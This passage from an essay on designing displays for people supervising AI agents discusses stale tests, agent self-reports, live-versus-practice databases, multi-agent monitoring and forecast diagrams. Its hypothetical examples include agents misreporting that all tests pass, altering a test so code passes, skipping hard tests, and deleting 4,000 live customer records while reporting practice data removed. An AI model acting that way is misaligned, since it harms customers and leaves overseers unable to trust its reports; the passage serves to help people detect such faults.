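| Last check | Today 14:05 |

The programmer can now see that the tests are out of date and that three are missing. She doesn't have to understand the agent's reasoning or reread its code. She can run the tests again from a fresh copy, which may take the computer a few minutes but requires almost none of her time.

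The time of the last check would have been misleading by itself. On the *Royal Majesty*, the age of the last satellite fix would have exposed the problem, but here the check is three minutes old and only the tests are stale. Different faults show up in different items:

| Fault | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The agent used old tests | The version of the tests |
| It changed the code again after testing | The last check is earlier than the last change |
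| It altered a test so that the code would pass | A test file appears among the files changed |
| It skipped the tests that were hard to run | The raw result lists skipped tests |
| No test covers the fault | Nothing on this screen |

All these items except the summary must come from the software that stores the files and runs the tests. If the agent fills in the version itself, it may write "newest" for the same reason it wrote "all tests pass". The screen would then appear to show evidence while only repeating the agent's claim at greater length.

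A computer should also compare the two versions and not report a pass when they differ, but the display is still useful for faults that no rule covers, such as a test run against last year's prices.

Passing tests also verify less than they seem to. Although a failed test shows that the code or the test is wrong, a passing test shows only that the code handles the cases somebody thought to include. If the newest tests had also omitted the two-coat basket, no item on the screen would have shown a problem, and the customer would still have paid the wrong price.

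### A live system taken for a test

Suppose an agent is told to clear out a practice copy of the shop's customer database, but a settings error connects it to the live one. The agent deletes 4,000 customer records and reports that it has removed the practice data. Its log looks sensible to anyone who reads it, because every line describes the database as a practice copy.

The agent may be unable to tell from the records whether it is working in the live database or a practice copy. A good practice copy is made to resemble the live database, so both may contain the same names, addresses and orders. If the records are identical, more reasoning about them will not show the agent which database it is using.

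A label that identifies a database as a practice copy helps only if it comes from somewhere other than the agent's instructions, because otherwise it repeats any error in them. The database server could supply its own label, and the display could add something that a practice copy would normally lack, such as "last customer order: 6 seconds ago". A person who sees "practice copy" beside a recent customer order has good reason to stop the agent.

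She has to see the line before the deletion, though, and an agent can delete 4,000 records faster than she can read it. So the display should appear when the agent asks permission for a step that is hard to undo. Giving the agent a password that works only on the practice copy would be even safer, because a wrong connection would then fail without anyone having to notice it.

### Following many agents at once

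Supervision gets harder when one person is responsible for many agents. Suppose a supervisor has twenty agents that each report every 20 minutes, for a total of 60 reports an hour. If a careful check takes 4 minutes, she can check at most 15 reports an hour, or one in four. If she picks them at random, she will miss three quarters of the errors on average, even if her checks are perfect and she does nothing else.

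A screen showing the tested and newest versions side by side would reduce this burden. At five seconds per comparison, all 60 would take five minutes. But scanning hundreds of nearly identical lines for a rare mismatch is dull, and people miss things, so software should sort the mismatches to the top.

Agreement between agents is also weaker evidence than it looks. If all twenty agents copied their tests from the same outdated folder, their reports of success may share the same error. A display could show this common-mode failure by grouping agents by the files and services they depend on. The programmer would then see that all twenty depend on the same old folder.

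Reports cover only what agents have already done. In a separate heuristic, C13, Jalaeian and colleagues say a display should let users reasonably predict what automation will do next. This includes the inputs the system is likely to receive, the outputs it will compute from them, and possibly how the system itself is changing. Without such predictions, they write, people can only react, and in fast work they may not have time to recover.

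Woods proposes "What's Next" diagrams, which show what the software agents in a group will do next, given the other events and activities under way. He lists two kinds of view, "local-out" and "regional-around". The names suggest that the first starts from a single agent and works outwards, and that the second covers everything happening in an area. The period the diagrams cover can change with the situation.

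A simple version for the shop might be a shared timeline of the agents' plans. Suppose one agent plans to delete an old price table at 14:10, and another plans to produce a sales report from that table at 14:15. On the timeline, the programmer can see the conflict before the first agent acts. With separate logs, each of which looks fine, she would probably discover it when the report failed.

Woods says that custom examples of the diagrams exist but that there are no tools for building them at scale. He presents no results from tests with users. A useful test would compare people who have the diagram with people who have only the agents' logs, counting the conflicts each group prevents and the times it interrupts agents that were doing the right thing.

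Language-model agents may also be harder to forecast than aircraft automation, much of which follows fixed rules. An agent often chooses its next step after reading the result of the last one. If each step goes as forecast 90% of the time, the next five will all do so only 59% of the time, and the next ten only 35%. A diagram would therefore be misleading if it showed the tenth step as being as certain as the first.

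The forecast can also repeat the agent's mistakes. If it comes from the agent's own plan, the line for 14:10 will read "delete records from practice copy" even when the database is live. To reveal this, the diagram would have to show beside each planned step what the step depends on, with a current reading from the system concerned, such as "practice copy (server reports: live)".

A second language model could read all the logs and pass on only the problems. Woods warns that people monitoring automation that itself monitors automation need to be able to observe new things. The programmer, for example, needs to see what the second model read. If it read only the agents' summaries, it may have accepted "all tests pass" twenty times. The absence of a reported problem is better evidence that the tests passed if the model read the raw results and the version of the tests. The screen should list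 the second model's inputs beside its conclusion, so that she can tell whether it checked the tests or only the agents' summaries.
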